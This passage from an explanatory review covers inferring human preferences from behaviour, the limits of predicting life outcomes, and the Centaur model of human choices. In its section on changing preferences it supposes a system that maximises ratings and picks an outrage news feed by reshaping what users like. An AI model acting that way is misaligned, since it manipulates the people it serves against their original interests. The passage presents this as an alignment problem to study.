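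The commuter in the bottom row prefers the bus but usually takes the train, because a negative β makes worse options more likely. This is an implausible account of most commuting, but people do reliably choose some things they would rather not, such as another hour on their phone at midnight. Researchers sensibly exclude the bottom row by requiring β to be positive, but they could not have learned this from the 73%.

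### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't separate what they want from how irrational they are. Scientists often use this method when several explanations fit the data equally well.

They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. They also assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Many pairs of reward function and planner still fit. Take someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and keeps telling friends that they want to stop:

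- They want to stop, but are bad at resisting cravings.
- They want to do exactly what they do, complaining included, and are perfectly rational.
- They want nothing at all and act out of habit.
- They hate everything they do and always choose the worst action available.

Any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. An AI that makes no assumptions about the planner therefore can't rule out serious failure. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the behaviour will be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

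Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than a full description of the behaviour.
2. The absurd pairs need little more than that description. For example, the reward function can give 1 point for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner can pick the action with the most points.
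3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. A sensible pair also has to contain information about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably more complex.

The first three steps require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is a single character. Step 4 is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of their behaviour would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

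The conclusion holds even if step 4 is wrong. If a sensible pair is as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity can't be used to choose between them. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks low scores instead of high ones. The mirror image produces the same behaviour, and its program is about two minus signs longer. An AI that adopted it would try to bring about whatever the person most dislikes.

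Asking people what they want isn't enough to solve the problem, because answering is also behaviour. The smoker's complaints fit all four accounts. We can treat them as evidence of a wish to stop only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They think that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes. They also think that a few modest assumptions may be enough to infer the rest from data, so they don't see their result as a reason for despair.

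All these pairs predict the same actions, so none of this affects a model that only has to predict the smoker or copy them.

One early proposal, tested by Rohin Shah and colleagues in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), was to learn people's biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents with known biases planned their moves in small grids, then used it to infer what the agents wanted. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so crudely that it lost more accuracy than it gained. Better networks may well have removed that obstacle, but the method would still need an assumption, because it worked only if the program was given some of the rewards in advance or initially assumed that the agents were close to rational.

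### When the behavioural model is wrong

For the most common behavioural models, Skalse and Abate worked out how much error a program can tolerate in its assumption about how people choose. If people follow the softmax rule and the program has the wrong positive value of β, it will still rank every course of action correctly. If it only has to find the best course of action, people need not follow the softmax rule at all, as long as they have some chance of taking every action and are most likely to take the best one. By contrast, a program that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

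None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how people weigh the future. Modellers usually represent impatience with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each day of delay. Suppose a student is equally likely to choose an evening out today or a good mark in ten days. If the student's daily factor is 0.9, the mark must be worth about 2.9 evenings out, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A program that assumes a factor of 0.99 would infer that the mark is worth only 1.1 evenings. If it then chose for the student between the mark and two evenings out, both available immediately, it would pick the evenings, although the student would prefer the mark.

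The program can also be wrong about what people's actions lead to, or about which options they have, for example if it counts the train as an option for bus passengers who can't afford it. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues in which errors about the available options were sometimes catastrophic.

Even the right behavioural model leaves some ambiguity about what people want. Suppose the bus is on time half the time. One commuter gives an on-time bus a value of 4 and a late one 0, while another doesn't mind lateness and gives both a value of 2. The bus is worth 2 on average to each of them. If the train is worth 1 and β is 1, both commuters take the bus 73% of the time.

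Now suppose that roadworks make the bus punctual only 10% of the time. For the commuter who hates lateness, its average value falls to 0.4, and they take it on 35% of journeys. The other commuter still takes it on 73%. The old records don't distinguish the two commuters, so this ambiguity also affects imitation, but only after conditions change. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models, ambiguity of this kind is harmless as long as the program uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it. In a different environment, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can differ by as much as Skalse and Abate's measure allows.

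This is true however small the change in the environment. A commuter who valued a punctual bus at 102 and a late one at −98 would also value the bus at 2 on average if it were punctual 50% of the time. If it were punctual only 49% of the time, its average value would fall to 0 and the train would be better. Excluding such commuters requires another assumption, even though nobody feels that strongly about a bus. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that inference usually fails. Skalse and Abate also report more encouraging earlier findings that records from several different environments reduce the ambiguity and that more accurate behavioural models reduce the errors.

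### Buying a gym membership

A constant discount factor implies that people never change their minds just because time has passed. People do, and hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits many experiments better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example about a gym.

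Buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. If k is 1, the weights for the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they prefer it to going home. Once they have the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

People with exactly these values might do any of three things when offered a gym membership. A resolute person buys it and exercises, a naive person buys it but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated person predicts that they wouldn't use it and doesn't buy it. If a program assumed a constant discount factor, the obvious inference from the naive person's behaviour would be that they enjoy buying memberships.

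The problem remains even if the program knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic discounter but makes different actions best for someone with a constant discount factor. The exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a one-step delay. We therefore can't learn from behaviour alone what this person would do if they stopped changing their mind. The program could still predict that the naive person will go home. But to be helpful, it would have to choose between what the person wants at the reception desk and what they want in the changing room, and no further data would settle that choice.

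### People who are still finding out what they like

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people already know what is good for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who don't, such as a viewer who is still trying out different kinds of film. An observer sees what the viewer watches but not how much they enjoy it.

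The first assumption is only that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average gap between what they watch and what would have suited them best shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn the viewer's favourite simply by guessing that it is whatever they watched last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the viewer's own.

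The observer can't be sure of learning anything else. A viewer who watches a thriller every night may like every kind of film equally or like only thrillers, and is a no-regret learner in both cases. No method can distinguish the two cases, so a streaming service that lost its thrillers would not know what to recommend to this viewer.

The observer can learn much more from a viewer who chooses by the softmax rule and whose estimates of their own enjoyment gradually become accurate. This viewer never stops watching second choices, and how often they do shows how much they like them. Suppose they spend 20 nights alternating between thrillers and comedies, then settle into watching thrillers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of 1. The overall proportions would imply a difference of 0.78 after 100 nights and 0.98 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting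 choices in this way recovers the values of all the options, with an average error that shrinks to zero. They conjecture that a better method could match the viewer's eventual choice probabilities with an error that doesn't depend on how rarely the viewer picks the least popular option.

We can learn more from a viewer who keeps making mistakes than from one who stops, because the softmax viewer's mistakes reflect their preferences. This viewer chooses bad options less often than mediocre ones. The guarantee depends on this pattern and on the observer knowing β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is not a realistic model of people with limited minds, since a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

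The viewer's learning also affects imitation. A model trained to imitate the viewer's choices on the first 20 nights would keep alternating between thrillers and comedies long after the viewer had stopped.

### Preferences that an AI can change

These results assume that people have settled preferences, even if they haven't discovered them yet. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that values shape behaviour and behaviour shapes values, so an AI should not treat people's values as fixed. They add that people compromise in the short term. An employee who values honesty might withhold information from a client because a manager asks for it during a negotiation. A program that observed only the negotiation could infer that the employee doesn't care much about honesty.

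The problem is worse when the AI itself causes the change. Suppose someone rates a balanced news feed 6 out of 10 and a feed full of outrage 2. After a month of outrage, they would rate it 9 and the balanced feed 3. Over a year, their monthly ratings would total 12 × 6 = 72 for the balanced feed and 2 + 11 × 9 = 101 for the outrage feed. A system that maximises total ratings would choose the outrage feed, even if it predicted every rating correctly.

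Whether the person is better off depends on whether we use their original or their new ratings. A year of outrage is worth 24 and a year of balance 72 by their original tastes, but outrage is worth 108 and balance 36 by their new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) presents a mathematical framework for such cases, in which the reward function can change and the AI's actions can affect it. The paper compares eight definitions of how an AI could serve a person whose preferences change. Each one either allowed influence that the person might not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use.

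They also found that looking less far ahead can help. A system that maximises only this month's rating would choose the balanced feed, because 6 is more than 2. But it would never suggest a language course that is dull for the first month and rewarding afterwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an AI manipulative if it pushes people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. This definition seems right for someone who gambles more when tired. It doesn't help with the news feed, where the standard changes, and it requires the AI to know the person's reward function. A model that only predicts ratings avoids the problem until someone uses it to decide what people see.

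### Working out wants from other wants

People want many things that they never have a chance to show. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know the cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We can infer this without having seen the cousin run from a scorpion, because the cousin presumably wants other things, such as to stay healthy.

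De Font-Reaulx argues that most human values are connected in this way, and that researchers have made them look more chaotic than they are by representing them as a bare list of scores. On this account, an outcome's value to a person is how much they value it for its own sake plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and being free of it 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−15) = 10 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. A program that inferred from her vaccination only that she likes being vaccinated would have no basis for predicting that she would avoid a colleague with flu.

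This is a good answer to the worry that nobody could ever observe enough choices. De Font-Reaulx perhaps underestimates statistical methods, since people write down many of their reasons, and a language model trained on such text could also predict the cousin's view of scorpions. But the structure doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, the formula reverses the sign of everything else too, so someone who wants flu and always acts against their own wishes has values just as orderly as Miriam's.

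The method also relies on knowing what people believe. Someone who takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that they hate anchovies, we can guess that it was a mistake. A harder case is someone who wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help them do what they want or what they would want if they knew that smoking was harmful.

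### What the body needs

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that this approach misses some of what people value because it deals only with the brain's preferences. The body regulates its temperature and blood sugar, fights early cancers and keeps a pregnancy going, mostly without the person knowing. Miller counts these functions as values too. People can't report them and may never express them in a choice, so an AI could learn them only from biology and medicine. Sometimes they conflict with what a person says, as when someone with anorexia refuses food that their body urgently needs.

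Ryan Dobson replied to Miller that a thermostat may have a goal in some sense but doesn't understand it, and that what happens in the body matters only because it affects the person's experience. Miller responded to other critics that biological functions don't depend on how observers describe the body. For example, evolution shaped the immune system to keep people alive.

Even if Miller is right about that, it would not show that these functions are values an AI should serve. Evolution also shaped bodies to reproduce, but people who use contraception are not making a mistake about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Miller also accepts that an AI might sometimes have to side with the brain over the body, for example when a dying patient in severe pain has refused further treatment but their body is still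 fighting to survive.

Much of the practical point still holds if we treat the body's needs as means to things that people already want. Hardly anyone has a preference about their defences against cancer, but most people want to stay alive, and an AI that knows enough medicine can infer a preference about the defences from that, in the way de Font-Reaulx describes. Anorexia is a harder case, because deciding that the refusal of food is a symptom and not a wish requires a normative assumption that no record of behaviour can supply.

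None of this is a problem for imitation. A model that copies what people do will copy their neglect of their health as well.

### Roles instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor target for AI systems even when we know them. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and rational choice theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

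A travel assistant, for instance, might have to book what the client asks for, mention a much cheaper option once, and never try to change the client's tastes. It could follow these rules without knowing which row of the commuter table describes the client. The last rule would also prohibit the outrage feed's strategy, but someone would still have to decide which recommendations count as trying to change a person's tastes.

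Norms are easier to learn than private wants in one respect, since people state them openly and correct each other when they break them. But a record of how assistants behave includes lapses as well as behaviour that follows the norms, so a program can't learn the norms from that record unless it can tell the two apart. The assistant also needs to understand what the client means. If a client asks for "the usual" during a train strike, the assistant has to guess what they liked about the usual journey.

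Tzeng and Dignum also favour negotiation, because people's values conflict. In their example of a city planning project, residents, developers and advocacy groups discuss a draft and the planner revises it. Whether a negotiation like this produces good norms depends on who takes part and how much power they have. An assistant could follow its role perfectly and still ignore what a group wants if that group was left out of the negotiation.

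## Prediction studies of lives and social outcomes

A forecast of what will happen to someone can eventually be checked against what happens, whereas a claim about what they want is hard to check. Birhane's argument from complexity implied that forecasts about individuals must fall short, but did not establish by how much. Social scientists have tried to measure the shortfall by training models on records of people's lives and testing them on people left out of the training data.

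### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected information from parents, carers and teachers, and later from the children, in six rounds between birth and age 15. In 2017, before the age-15 data were public, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues used the study for an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. Entrants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received six age-15 outcomes for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job,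 and whether that carer had taken part in job training.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that none of the 160 teams made very accurate predictions. The best R² was 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. R² compares squared errors, so with an R² of 0.19, a typical error was only 10% smaller than from guessing the average grade for every child (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). The winners also did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables an expert had picked.

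The teams used very different methods, but the size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method. When one team's prediction of a child's grades was far off, the other teams' predictions tended to be far off too. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the data lacked information every team would have needed.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across the Challenge's three yes-or-no outcomes, because 21% of carers had lost a job but only 6% of families had faced eviction. A model can also make useful predictions about a rare event and still have a low R². Suppose a model correctly identifies the one-ninth of families who each have a 30% chance of eviction, while the rest have a 3% chance. The overall rate is 6%, and more than half of all evictions happen in the small group, so the model would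 help a charity decide whom to call. Yet its R² is only 0.13, because most families in the small group keep their homes. The best scores for eviction in the Challenge were close to zero, so its models did not make predictions as useful as these.

### Nearly five hundred outcomes

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, therefore predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, again using data up to age nine. Their program automated the whole process, trying up to 15,160 models for each outcome. These combined 17 types of model with various settings and ways of selecting variables. With so many candidates, some will look good by luck, so the program chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another.

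The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also measured "skill", a term from weather forecasting for the improvement over a very simple forecast. Their simple forecast was a regression on the single variable most closely related to each outcome. The median skill was 0.01.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict than the median, as these examples show.

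| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² from one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's measured body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Carer ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Child's waist measurement | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Most of these outcomes change slowly or predictably, and one variable usually provided most of the predictive accuracy. With the child's sex as its only variable, the simple model predicted height less well than the chosen model, but it caught up when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at age nine relative to other children. The chosen model did worse than the single variable for waist measurements, as it did for 31% of all the outcomes. About 2,000 families are too few to choose reliably among thousands of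 models.

Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes that concerned only the child. Scales that combine several questions were also somewhat more predictable than single questions (0.06 compared with 0.02), probably because chance variation in individual answers partly cancels out.

These results are provisional because they come from half of the sample. Cantrell and colleagues will repeat the analysis on the other half after reviewers have commented. They used only established methods, leaving out newer ones such as TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to handle many different tables of data, and models that represent a life as a sequence of events. A specialist might also make better predictions by tailoring a model to one outcome. The improvement seems likely to be small, because the automatic procedure did about as well as the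 Challenge's winners on the five outcomes the two studies share.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to separate the error due to missing information from the error that a better model could remove. If X is everything the data contain about a person, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction, then

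E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²],

where E stands for an average. The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. The second is the learning error, which comes from the gap between the prediction and the true average for those people.

Suppose that, among children who gave the same answers, half have an average grade of 2 and half have 3. The best single prediction for all of them is 2.5. It is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the irreducible error is 0.5², or 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 0.34. A better method could remove the 0.09. To reduce the 0.25, researchers would have to ask another question that helps to tell the two halves apart.

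To find out what the Challenge's data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many whose child's grades had been much higher or lower than the winning model predicted. One child, Charles, attended an online school and mostly did well, working in the dining room under his parents' supervision. During the term used to test the prediction, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. His mother then said "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. The survey data used for the predictions ended at age nine, so they could not have included any of these events.

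Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. While her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. The survey had no questions about such help, though it could have included them.

These stories are plausible, but people can nearly always find an explanation for something that has already happened. Plenty of children with helpful neighbours presumably get ordinary grades. The interviewers did not know the predicted or actual grades, which reduces the risk of leading questions but not the risk that hindsight shaped the families' accounts. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

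Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but might increase the learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every family is therefore unique, and a model has to learn which differences matter. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, there would still be 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 families. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

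For these reasons, Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions from surveys of this type to usually be poor. They mention two possible exceptions. One is an outcome that a few variables predict well, such as one that can be predicted well from its past value. The other is a forecast over a very short time, such as a day.

### Hit songs and retweets

When people copy one another, one person's chance choice can affect what thousands of others do. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. Their 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded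 each song. The researchers randomly split this second group among eight separate "worlds", each of which started with zero downloads and showed only its own counts.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads than popular songs did among people who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs by popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent participants. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

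An imaginary market with two equally good songs shows how this works. Each song starts with one download, and each visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first visitor is equally likely to pick either song, but the second has a two-thirds chance of picking the same one as the first. After many visitors the shares settle, and each song's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Nobody could forecast that share at the start, even with complete knowledge of the songs and the rule. Early leads tend to last, though, so after 100 visitors we could usually forecast it to within about ten percentage points.

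As with Peters's gamble, a model of this market can correctly predict the full range of possible results without being able to predict the winner.

Salganik and colleagues concluded that this kind of unpredictability is inherent in the process, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not eliminate it. The worlds did differ in who arrived and in what order, so a forecaster who knew this beforehand might have done better, but no real forecaster will ever have that information. The size of the effect outside the experiment is harder to judge, since real markets also have advertising, critics and far more songs. Salganik and colleagues suspected that social influence is much stronger in real markets.

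Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied a real case by trying to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before the first post. Many earlier studies used data from a post's first few hours to predict its later spread. Such forecasts are more accurate for the same reason that we could forecast the two-song market after 100 visitors, but they don't help anyone decide what to post.

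Martin and colleagues had 852 million posts from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. Information about a link's content gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how well the same link had spread before. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. When they added how often other people had reposted that user's earlier posts, the R² rose to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. This variable alone predicted almost as well as all the others together, much as one variable usually did in Cantrell and colleagues' study.

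That left more than half of the variance unexplained, and Martin and colleagues suspected that much of it was chance. To estimate how much chance alone limits prediction, they simulated 8 billion cascades, or chains of reposts, in an artificial network of 7 million users. The simulated forecaster knew exactly who had started each cascade and how contagious the content was. When all content was equally contagious, the forecaster's R² was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the most contagious content produces cascades that are larger and more variable in size. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge reduced R² further.

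The simulation's limit applies to cascades that follow its rules, and real cascades may spread differently. The real data also described content with crude features, such as the website, a subject category and one of 100 topics. A model that processed the articles and pictures themselves might predict better, although nothing in the study indicates by how much.

Martin and colleagues also discuss an earlier model of Twitter that had an R² of only about 0.34 for individual cascades. On average, its predictions almost perfectly matched the actual sizes, with an R² of about 0.98. An advertiser who pays for thousands of posts could therefore rely on the model, even though it could not reliably predict how far a single post would spread.

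### Where prediction works better

Daily movement meets both of the conditions under which Lundberg and colleagues thought prediction might succeed, because people repeat their journeys and the forecast need only cover the next hour. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and two colleagues studied three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people. They calculated from the regularity of each person's movements between phone masts that even an ideal algorithm could predict the person's next location at most about 93% of the time. Simply guessing the person's most frequent location at that hour was right about 70% of the time. Much of this success presumably comes from predicting that people will be at home at night, and unusual journeys are still hard to predict.

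Some outcomes are fairly predictable over longer periods too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports a study in which R² reached 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties. Total income and employment were much harder to predict in the same study.

Denmark and the Netherlands keep official registers that cover almost everyone, which should greatly reduce the problem of too few cases. A model called life2vec uses Danish work and health records and treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that it predicted deaths with about 78% accuracy, better than its developers' simple baseline models.

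Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome is. If 2% of an age group die within the forecast period, predicting that everyone will survive is 98% accurate. In the same group, a model that correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive will give about 14 false alarms for every death it correctly predicts. It could still be useful to an insurer, who, like Halley, needs to know which groups have higher risks.

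Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, compared registers with a much smaller survey. They organised a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. The registers covered about 6 million people and included data on their work, education, housing and relatives. The survey had known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it recorded whether and when they intended to have children.

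The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
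| Share of the sample who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because high F1 scores are easier to achieve when the outcome is more common. Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, and the survey model's score fell to 0.68 with one adjustment and 0.63 with the other. With so few people in the test, 0.63 is not clearly different from 0.59. Better evidence for the survey model is that it had smaller squared errors when both models made predictions for the same survey participants.

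Most of the survey's advantage came from the questions about intentions. A model that used only those questions scored 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries scored no higher. The registers mostly contain what people have done, and millions of such records did not make up for the lack of a direct question about their plans.

Two newer types of model scored slightly lower than the winning register model, which used a conventional method based on decision trees. One team adapted a version of life2vec to the task, and another trained a large language model on ordinary-language descriptions of people's lives. Both models scored 0.57. The winning model's score barely improved once it had about 100,000 people to learn from, so more people would not have helped much, at least with that method.

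Some of the remaining error comes from the biology of reproduction. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which people's intentions never changed and everyone acted on them, so only luck in conceiving, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure could make a prediction wrong. A model that knew each person's age, intentions and whether they had a partner scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on simulated data that matched the survey, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. These chance events therefore explain only part of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. Real people also separate, lose jobs and change their minds, so the highest achievable score is probably lower than in the simulation.

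Text may contain information that both surveys and registers miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, for example, used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The study covers only one cohort, and schooling has changed a great deal since its members were at school.

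### What a low score can establish

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out two conditions that must hold for the Challenge's low scores to show that lives are inherently unpredictable. First, the models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible prediction from the available variables. Second, the low scores must not result from missing variables or from the way the researchers defined the outcomes.

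The 160 teams partly met the first condition, but 4,242 families are few for 12,942 variables. Lola's case casts doubt on the second. The sample also has a larger share of poor families than the US population, and adolescence is an unusually changeable time of life. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude more narrowly that models can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but usually not very accurately from the data typically available.

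Even that conclusion depends on how far ahead the models predict. Public agencies that use such models often need predictions only for the next few weeks or months, and Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to decline over longer periods. An agency's model may therefore be more accurate than a six-year forecast suggests. But they trained and tested their models on children from the same cohort, whereas an agency has to apply patterns from past cases to new ones, when conditions may have changed.

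As Lundberg and colleagues point out, researchers who predict individuals poorly may still estimate group averages well.

It is much harder to show that no possible data or method could do better, because each child grows up only once. Nobody can rerun Charles's childhood to see how often he ends up in the basement. Salganik and colleagues could rerun their music market, and Sivak and colleagues could rerun conception in a simulation, so both had more direct evidence about the role of chance.

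The limits on prediction in these studies apply only to forecasts made at a particular time. A forecaster who asked the same Dutch residents every month whether they were expecting a baby could predict most births several months ahead. A model with fixed parameters could do the same if it kept receiving the latest answers.

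## Laboratory studies of models trained on human choices

People's choices in laboratory experiments are much easier to forecast than their lives. The forecast covers the next few seconds instead of the next six years, the experimenter controls what participants see, and the model can receive each choice before it predicts the next one. If a model with fixed parameters can predict individuals anywhere, it should do so in the laboratory.

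Centaur is the best-known attempt to build a single model that can predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced this language model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in 2025. Most models in psychology deal with only one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles.

### Building Centaur

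The researchers first rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each session opens with the instructions, for example that the participant will choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C. Each choice then has its own line, recording, for instance, that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points. Other experiments involve gambles, memory for letters, or learning to predict the weather from tarot cards.

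They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept the original parameters frozen and trained only a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training rewarded the model for predicting the keys that people pressed, but not for predicting the instructions or the results. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

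Centaur's developers made more modest claims in their Nature article than in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024). Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) recall in *Not Even Wrong* that the developers originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The Nature article describes a model that predicts behaviour across many settings as a first step towards a unified theory, and leaves the theory itself to future research.

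### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison.

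They also tested the models on experiments that were not in the training data. One changed the story in a training task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another had three slot machines, where the closest training experiments had two. A third used questions in logic, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table converts the scores into the typical probability that each model gave to people's actual choices, which is exp(−score).

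| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third slot machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none |

The gains on familiar experiments are real but moderate. The logic result is weaker than it looks. The questions were based on the US Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, a model that gave each answer a 20% chance would have done slightly better than Centaur.

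The specialised models were also at a disadvantage because they had to predict the choices of people they had never been fitted to. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, researchers normally fit such a model to each participant separately and test it on other choices by the same person. The comparison is a fair test of what a model captures about people in general, but it doesn't show how well the specialised models work in their usual role.

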